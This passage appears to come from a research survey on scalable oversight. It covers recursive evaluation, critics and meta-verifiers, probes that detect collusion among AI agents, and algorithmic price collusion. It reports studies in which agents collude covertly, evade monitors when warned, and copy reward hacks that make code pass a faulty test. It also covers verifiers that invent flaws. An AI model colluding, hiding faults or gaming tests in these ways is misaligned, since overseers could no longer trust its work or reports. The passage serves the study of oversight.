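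Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, one of which was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. Such a question is easy to split, since 64 shuffles are 32 shuffles followed by 32 more. The agents learned the puzzles almost as fast as agents trained on the true answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions. The experiment therefore shows that learning can build on itself without going wrong when the questions are split correctly. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show whether people can split up a real task.

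Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses the helpers to score the next agent's work instead of producing an answer for it to imitate. To train an agent that does research and writes papers, for instance, the user would first train a reviewer to check whether the experiments were done properly and whether the paper is clear, new and accurate. The reviewer's task must be narrower than the researcher's. The list of things to check must also be complete, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect of the work that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions.

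They compare the hoped-for result to a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps produce another aligned agent, the whole chain is aligned. This works only if errors don't grow from one link to the next. They suggest using several helpers at once, or training helpers to look for earlier mistakes, so that small errors shrink.

### Summarising a book nobody has read

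The best-known test on a realistic task is OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people compared summaries using only the text the model had been given. They could therefore train it without reading the books. Reading them would have made each judgement of a full summary more than 50 times as expensive.

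Paid participants read 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

The ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any of the separate steps. This can happen when a mistake at one level is passed on to the next. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the heroine's hand, which the wider chapter makes clear is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that it was a proposal of marriage. At the next level, a person would see that false statement as part of the source text and would mark a new summary as accurate for repeating it. The overseers at each level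 can do their job perfectly and still pass on the error, because their job doesn't include checking the level below.

Splitting a task can also lose information that no single part contains. A clue in a mystery may look unimportant until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build slowly through details too small for any chapter summary. An overseer of a large software project would face a similar problem if a security flaw arose from how several harmless-looking files worked together. One advantage of the method is that a person who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it back through the levels of summary to the original text.

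Training on the higher levels did not improve the summaries, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect that errors from lower levels made the higher tasks harder to learn. Extra training on the lowest level usually improved the summaries one level up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) nevertheless suggests splitting up AI safety research in a similar way, arguing that better training and tools for human judges are unlikely to be enough.

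### Is judging a critique easier than judging the answer?

All recursive evaluation depends on some version of the assumption that checking is easier than doing. For criticism, this means that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer it criticises. A referee may be unable to certify a 50-page proof, but if a critic says that line 12 divides by zero, the referee only has to check line 12.

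*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from difficult mathematics problems. Models checked their own solutions step by step, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would judge correctly exactly the share it had got right. A higher score shows only that checking is better than approving everything.

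*Variation in Verification* (2025) pairs 15 models that produce answers with 15 that check them. The checkers accepted nearly all the right answers from strong models, but they had more trouble rejecting wrong answers from strong models than from weaker ones. The strong models' wrong answers contained fewer obvious faults, such as self-contradictions. However, OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that larger models' skill at criticising their own summaries grew faster than the difficulty of criticising those summaries. Recursive evaluation depends on this trend, but the paper gives no strong reason to think it is fundamental and leaves open whether it would survive reinforcement learning.

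A weak critic may be useful even when its verdicts can't be trusted. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that weaker models' critiques helped stronger models revise their answers, provided the researchers filtered out poor critiques. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction, and the stronger model works out the revision. This relies on the stronger model trying to improve its answer, which an overseer can't assume.

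### Critiques of critiques

If judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, judging a critique of a critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates on exam questions, 64 per subject. Some people answered a question. Others saw two of these answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the next level, people saw two critiques as well as the original answers. Because each level uses more human work, the researchers also calculated how well a majority vote among first-level critics would have done with about the same total effort.

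| Subject | Answer alone | One critique | Vote among critics | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Criticising two answers worked much better than answering from scratch. Adding critiques of critiques is harder to justify, because they beat a vote among critics by only about two and a half questions in mathematics and by fewer than two everywhere else (one question is worth 1.6 percentage points). People were usually faster and more confident at higher levels, which is consistent with the task getting easier, although growing confidence in an overseer is not always a good sign.

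The researchers then gave the same people AI answers to harder questions, along with the AI's critiques of those answers and its critiques of the critiques.

| Exam and AI model | Person alone | AI alone | Person sees AI answers | Person also sees critiques | Person also sees critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
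| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Encouragingly, people who saw two AI answers did better than the AI in all four cases, though they did worse than it on their own. But the last level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, and with only 64 questions, most of these differences could be chance. Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the AI always got right or always got wrong. An overseer most needs help with the questions the AI always gets wrong, because the two answers may agree, leaving the overseer no reason to look closer.

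Models did badly when they had to criticise critiques without people. On hard questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 98% of the time when both answers it saw were right, 56% when one was right and 1% when both were wrong. Further levels hardly changed these figures. Some algebra shows why such a chain achieves so little. If each answer is independently right with probability a, a critic that accepts any answer on which both agree and guesses when they differ will be right with probability

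a² + ½ × 2a(1 − a) = a.

In this case, criticism adds nothing, however many levels there are. Critics improve accuracy only by settling disagreements better than chance or by rejecting a shared mistake, and this model could barely do either. Correlated errors make matters worse by turning disagreements into shared mistakes. The models were small by current standards, and none had special training in criticism.

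### Training critics and checking their work

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much training can improve a *verifier*, here a model that grades mathematical proofs as 0, ½ or 1. DeepSeek first rewarded the verifier according to how close its grade came to an expert's, so it could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the alleged flaws existed and justified the grade. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so part of it could come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier scores too highly.

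The same loophole probably exists elsewhere. *Counsel* (2026), which collects human assessments of AI judges' criticisms of agents' work, notes that earlier tests mostly checked only the judges' final verdicts.

DeepSeek then used the two models to replace its human graders. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent criticisms, and the meta-verifier voted on whether each was justified. A proof received a low grade if the meta-verifier upheld enough of the harshest criticisms, and full marks if it upheld no criticism at all. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, all the grades came from this procedure, and spot checks showed that the grades agreed well with experts' judgments. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on a university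 competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts confirmed those results.

This is the clearest success for recursive evaluation so far. People trained one model, the verifier, to judge proofs and another, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's criticisms, and then largely withdrew. But the meta-verifier can only reject false criticisms, so it can't catch a flaw that the verifier fails to mention. Running the verifier repeatedly helps with flaws it sometimes detects, but not with flaws it can never detect. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, 64 independent attempts will all miss that flaw in only about one in 850 proofs.

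Errors can also pass between levels when a critic remembers earlier discussion of the work it is judging. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which AI critics review attempts at open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that remembered the earlier discussion accepted an incomplete proof at seven different points. A fresh critic rejected it every time, and human referees agreed with the fresh critic. Starting again with no memory takes little effort and seems well worth doing, but it does not prevent every error. On other problems, a critic accepted a proof with an unsupported step and rejected one that needed only minor changes.

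Mathematics may be unusually well suited to these oversight methods because experts agree on what counts as a flaw. Companies have been slow to adopt the methods more widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight procedure in production, although DeepSeek's training method comes close.

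*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to testing models on questions that people can no longer mark. One model writes a question, another answers it, and the first tries to find a specific error in the answer. A panel of other models rules on the alleged error, and people decide only when the panel disagrees. An answer counts as correct if no objection succeeds. The resulting ranking of eight models correlated well with conventional tests and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges. This is good evidence that a weak judge can rule on narrow objections in mathematics.

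Ranking models this way is easier than deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Marro and colleagues state that an answer can survive because it is right or because the critics were not good enough. Suppose half of all answers are right and critics expose 80% of the wrong ones. Then 83% of the surviving answers are right. If subtler mistakes cut the critics' success rate to 40%, that share falls to 63%, and the only change the judges would see is fewer objections.

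## Experiments on detecting collusion among AI agents

A critic that notices a fault may keep quiet about it. An overseer who only counts objections cannot tell this apart from an honest failure to find the fault, so researchers have looked for other signs of collusion in how agents agree, what they write, and what happens inside the models as they write.

### What agreement can tell an overseer

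A unanimous verdict from several AI judges can be less reliable than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models on whether one sentence followed from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of similar skill would have been right 99.99% of the time.

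The average correlation between these judges' errors was 0.39. At that level, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

Juries drawn from a single model are worse. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by asking one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers. On deliberately misleading comparisons, the error correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. At 0.95, five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have. Mixing probably helps somewhat, since 0.39 is far below 0.95, but the two figures come from different tasks.

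*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains why a better way of counting votes cannot solve this. Suppose every agent represents a case internally in the same way, and this representation leaves out the detail that decides the case. For example, a sound contract and an unsound one might differ only in a clause that none of the agents registers. The agents will then respond to both contracts in the same way, so no statistic calculated from their answers can separate the right consensus from the wrong one. The overseer needs information from outside the group, such as a person's reading of the contract.

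Correlated errors can also look like collusion, because copies of a model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 copies of a model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, which an overseer might mistake for an agreement between them.

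One way to distinguish collusion from correlated errors is to have the agents do the same work in isolation. Correlated errors should remain, while collusion that depends on contact should disappear. The experiment has to hide each agent's actions from the others as well as remove private messages, because Anthropic's simulated sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny when they could see only a public list. Even then, copies of the same agent that cooperate by reasoning about each other would look like agents with correlated errors.

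High correlation between checkers' errors also makes collusion harder to notice. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false claims, and collusion that lets through one more in every hundred raises this to 5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, both already accept 19.2%, and the same collusion raises this to 20.2%. The overseer would need a much larger sample to be sure of the difference in the second case.

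### Reading the agents' internal states

Colluding agents may write nothing suspicious, so *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of collusion in their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The paper's benchmark, NARCBench, includes 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on a decision. In half the runs, two of the agents had secret instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option, and could plan in private first. The researchers used the runs to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns which pattern of activations best separates colluders from honest agents.

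The probe gives each agent a score, and the monitor has to combine these into one verdict on the group. It can use the highest score, for example, or compare the two highest with the other two. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best in every case. The highest score works well when one agent's activations show strong signs of collusion, and an average works better when several agents each show weak signs, but an overseer seldom knows in advance which to expect.

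They report results as *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random colluding group above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the committee scenarios, detection reached 1.00 for all four models they tested. Without further training, the best method for each model also reached 0.99 or 1.00 on a card game with covert signals. Claude Sonnet, which read the game's conversations after seeing examples of committee collusion, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

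Collusion was harder to detect in six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories. When the researchers set the threshold to flag only 1% of honest groups, the best method caught 38% of colluding ones. This figure is rough because the test had only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

They then tested the probes on unprompted collusion. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. The researchers classed at least one agent's behavior as collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may simply have judged badly. This is hard to rule out because their working definition counts agents as colluding if they have been in contact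 and all take a harmful action, without requiring proof that the contact caused the action.

Probes also need access to every agent's activations. A developer has this access for its own models, but a company that rents models from a developer over the internet usually does not. If agents from several organisations work together, there may be no single overseer with access to all their activations.

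### Groups that only look like colluders

In the NARCBench committees, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) suspected that probes were detecting the instructions rather than the decision to follow them. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, they reused the 50 scenarios but made the detection task harder.

In their version, three to eight agents discuss a decision in public for four rounds and then vote. One option is better supported by the evidence, and the other is the target that colluders want the group to choose. At some point in the discussion, some of the agents receive a secret instruction to steer the group towards the target without being noticed. If two or more agents receive it, they also get a private channel. The monitor receives every public message and the activations behind it. It has no access to the private channel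 or anyone's instructions, and it does not know how many agents are colluding, if any. Before the vote, it has to flag any attempt at collusion, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

The honest groups include several that a careless monitor would flag:

| Honest group | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|
| Agents coordinate in private for a legitimate purpose | Treating private talk as collusion |
| Agents receive the instruction to collude and refuse | Detecting the instruction instead of the decision |
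| Agents openly state a preference for the target | Treating support for the target as collusion |
| A public announcement about costs favours the target | Treating a shared response to new information as collusion |

Real groups of agents do all these things, so a monitor that flagged them would be of little use. An early version of the benchmark did not include these groups, and a probe scored a perfect 1.00 on it. But the probe also flagged every "colluder" that had no partners, which suggests it was not detecting cooperation.

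### Three reasons the early results looked too good

If a monitor judges a group after the vote, the votes alone can reveal collusion. Mohsin and Rahman tested a rule that raised the alarm whenever anybody had voted for the target. It had an AUROC of 0.990 without examining any messages or activations, but it caught nothing before the vote. Language models that read the discussion had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. To stop a bad decision, an overseer needs the warning before the vote.

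The suspicion that detectors respond to the instruction to collude, rather than to collusion itself, was also largely right. A probe trained with the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from agents that had received the same instruction and refused (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, and their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

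They then trained a better probe, with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing and rescored the same public messages, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had mostly been detecting the instruction and the note that told refusers to decline. It also flagged 59% of the groups in which the colluders received the instruction but never acted on it.

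The comparison with monitors that read text was also misleading. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the public discussion contained little evidence to find. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe's large lead is therefore weak evidence about how well the text monitors read. The early stages of collusion may be just as hard to spot. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that some agents can identify willing partners in an open discussion, mostly without monitors flagging them.

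### What a probe can still detect

To test whether activations reveal the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them that joining was optional. All these agents received the same instruction, so a probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused could not rely on the instruction's presence. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. With the instruction removed, it still separated the original colluders from the original refusers with an AUROC of 0.73.

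The probe can therefore detect the decision, but not yet well enough to make a good alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its best version caught 45% of attempts, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms were for agents that coordinated honestly, perhaps because it had partly learned to detect private agreement.

A probe that detects instructions could still be useful where the overseer cannot read them, for example if an outsider has inserted instructions into an agent's input. It might also detect goals that come from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents on the replies of colluders, then gave them ordinary instructions that did not mention collusion. The probe that relied on instructions separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but with its original alarm threshold it flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups. The probe trained on decisions raised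 no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

When the researchers warned all the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. The study did not test agents trained to beat a probe, which might do better than agents merely told to. The agents were also fairly small models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

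### When collusion is rare

A monitor that does well in a test may still raise mostly false alarms in use if collusion is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of colluding groups and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and one group in 200 colludes. Among 20,000 groups, it would catch 90 of the 100 that collude and flag 995 of the 19,900 that are honest. Only 90 of its 1,085 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct.

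In general, if a share π of groups collude and the monitor flags a share r of those and a share f of honest groups, the share of alarms that are right is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

In a test where half the groups collude, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The next table applies the formula to the probes described above, still assuming that one group in 200 colludes.

| Monitor | Colluding groups caught | Honest groups flagged | Alarms that are right |
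|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| The example with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 31% |
| Mohsin and Rahman's probe for decisions | 45% | 1% | 18% |
| Rose and colleagues' best method on new kinds of task | 38% | 1% | 16% |

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect for a related problem, agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker. One of their detectors, with a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879, raised about 12 false alarms for every true one when attacks occurred in 2% of sessions. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 4% to 12%, depending on how many harmless sessions resembled attacks. In 11 published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, so those evaluations showed little about how the detectors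 would perform when attacks are rare.

An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still help. In the example, an overseer who investigates every alarm examines 1,085 groups instead of 20,000 and finds 90 of the 100 that collude. But shutting down or retraining every flagged group would mostly affect groups that aren't colluding.

A second monitor with the same error rates could narrow the search further. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, 62% of the groups that both flag are colluding, but if it makes the same mistakes, the figure stays at 8%. Correlated errors therefore weaken the monitors as well as the agents they watch, and two probes trained on the same examples are unlikely to make independent errors.

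### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also come to share a fault by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests. An agent could respond honestly, by accepting the failure or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by making its code return the wrong answer needed to pass.

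Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

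Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34% of these agents still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission to cheat and also shows agents how. Agents copied the same code more often when the record called it accepted, which supports the first explanation. They also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. A method alone had a smaller effect on agents working by themselves. When Vaid showed them a working cheat without saying where it came from, cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

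Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the spread appears to depend heavily on the task, since on another problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though Vaid had planted a cheater in every network.

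This behavior requires no secret plan. The cheats were in a record that everyone could read, so a monitor looking for hidden instructions or private messages would have found nothing. Copying also makes it harder to interpret comparisons between isolated and connected agents. If agents make more of the same errors once they can see each other's work, they may be colluding or following an example. An overseer who tested these agents one at a time would have seen 7% of them cheat and expected much the same from a team.

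*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar process in group decisions, where an agreeable agent adopts the apparent majority view, which makes the majority look larger to the next agent. Judges can avoid this by voting independently, but agents that build on one another's code can't work independently because they have to see that code.

Warnings from honest teammates worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, but leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.

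The choice of model mattered even more. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating would start on its own in ordinary use.

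## Market evidence on pricing algorithms that coordinate without agreement

Competition regulators, like overseers of AI agents, rely on rivalry between the parties they oversee. High prices can mean that sellers have stopped competing, but they can also come from high costs or strong demand. Pricing software makes these causes harder to tell apart because sellers' programs can coordinate without an agreement.

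### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices at the same moment. Each firm used a *Q-learning* algorithm, a simple program that learns by trial and error. The algorithms started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered only what both firms had charged in the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations. For every situation s and price a, the algorithm kept an estimate Q(s, a) of its future profit, and updated it after trying that price:

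new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit this period + δ × best Q in the next situation).

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose whichever price had the highest estimate.

Each product cost 1 to make. Firms that considered only the current period would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

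(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

This ranged from 70% to 90% across all the learning settings tested, and was 85% in the main experiment. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone do not prove coordination, because the algorithms might not have learned that undercutting pays. The researchers therefore waited until learning had finished, then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. If both firms had been charging 1.78, the other firm typically cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. In most cases, prices returned to normal within five to seven periods.

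The simulation's demand formula shows why this makes undercutting unprofitable. At a price of 1.78, each firm earns about 0.323 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 earns 0.355 once, but if both then charge 1.54, each earns 0.250. The forced cut reduced the firm's overall profit in more than 95% of cases. This matches the condition for collusion in the repeated game between two checkers. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that the algorithms gave little weight to future profits, the profit measure fell from 85% to 16%.

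### Disputes about punishment and speed

Economists call collusion *genuine* if rewards and punishments sustain it, and *spurious* if the algorithms have merely missed a profitable price cut (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025). In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same simulated market and argue that punishment does not explain the high prices. They reproduced the retaliation after a price cut, but the rival also cut its price when they forced an algorithm to raise its price. In 914 of the pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so the recovery of prices after a cut is little evidence of what caused the recovery.

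They also calculated the most profitable way to exploit each partner's fixed strategy. Cutting the price for a single period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best plan raised profits by 17.5% on average. The high prices lasted because neither algorithm had found this plan. A more capable algorithm might find it, although a partner that was still learning could adapt.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired pricing algorithms that had not trained together and stopped them from learning further. The study's measure of how far prices rose above the competitive level fell by 80%. Changing partners could therefore disrupt this kind of coordination, but perhaps not for long, because profits partly recovered in an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues that let the algorithms keep learning.

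Another objection is that the algorithms learn too slowly to matter. At one price change an hour, a million periods of learning would take about 114 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern algorithm that could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or six years. In 36% of the tests, punishment made one-period price cuts unprofitable. But demand and costs would still have to stay constant for those six years, with no new competitors. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from training to the market.

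### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. German petrol stations have to report every price change in real time, which gives researchers detailed data and lets pricing software track rivals. But no public record shows which stations use such software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did from changes in how stations set prices.

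Clark and Ershov (2023), in their own *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the study's authors, explain the method. They looked for abrupt changes in four things:

- how often a station changed its price each day
- how quickly it responded to rivals
- how it responded to crude oil prices
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available. An earlier version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used three measures and identified about 30% of stations as adopters, so the classification depends on which measures are used.

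Stations that buy pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise the software, and that decision should depend little on conditions at any one station. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised *margins*, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

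In the 2021 version, margins rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, where both stations in a two-station market adopted. They did not rise significantly for an adopter with no local rivals, or for one whose only rival had not adopted. Better demand forecasts could raise margins without any loss of competition, but they would also have helped those stations. The 2024 version reports the same pattern for markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if all the stations adopted.

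The increase began about a year after both stations adopted pricing algorithms. By then, stations were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This looks more like punishment for undercutting than like the behaviour Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, where price increases and cuts provoked the same response. A Q-learning program that changed prices hourly would need far more than a year to learn this from scratch, but commercial software first trains on past data.

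The study shows more clearly that competition fell than how it fell. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that nobody knows whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, the provider's program could have used one station's data to set another's prices, which would be closer to an ordinary cartel with a go-between.

### Language models as pricing agents

Language models can come to charge more than the competitive price without years of practice in a market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in a market like Calvano's. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer. Within 300 periods, the agents were charging more than the competitive price.

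Small changes in the wording of instructions affected the prices agents set. Agents told to avoid anything that would undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that lower prices usually increase sales. When the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about a price war helped keep prices high. The main results also held for GPT-5.2.

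Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether such coordination persists when the sellers differ. They told some DeepSeek-R1 agents to care about long-term profit ("patient") and others to care only about short-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-term | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
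| One patient agent, one Q-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |

Adding sellers did not by itself lower prices until there were at least four. The last row is the most worrying for oversight, because a difference in capability barely reduced prices. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. It is less clear how much mixing algorithms helps, since Fish and colleagues report that their findings held when firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

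The way a firm connects a model to the market also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning algorithms ended up pricing near cost. Language models that set a price every period after reading the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high, but models that worked from summaries and updated their plans only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who inspected only the models and their instructions could miss this difference.

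### What outcome screens miss

Regulators often use *screens*, statistical tests that flag suspicious prices or bids, to look for coordination. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give examples from electricity markets, where regulators look for unusually similar prices and for generators that hold back supply together. In public procurement, regulators look for bidders who seem to take turns winning. A suspicious pattern then leads to a closer audit.

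Screening for collusion requires some idea of what competition would look like. Calvano and colleagues could calculate the competitive price because they had written the demand formula, and Assad's team could compare stations that adopted pricing software with those that had not. That comparison would be impossible if every station adopted the software. An overseer of AI critics has a harder task, since it would need to know how many faults honest critics would have found.

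Screens can also raise false alarms when agents are merely similar, and they can miss successful coordination, because there is no retaliation to observe if nobody undercuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices need not involve threats, because a seller that deploys an algorithm commits in advance to how it will respond.

Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that retaliate against price cuts. But the re-pairing experiment shows that an algorithm that keeps prices high with its usual rival may look competitive against an unfamiliar one, so regulators would have to test the algorithms that actually meet in the market, with the same data and settings. Overseers of AI agents could supplement outcome screens with detectors that read the agents' messages or activations, which competition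 regulators rarely have.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

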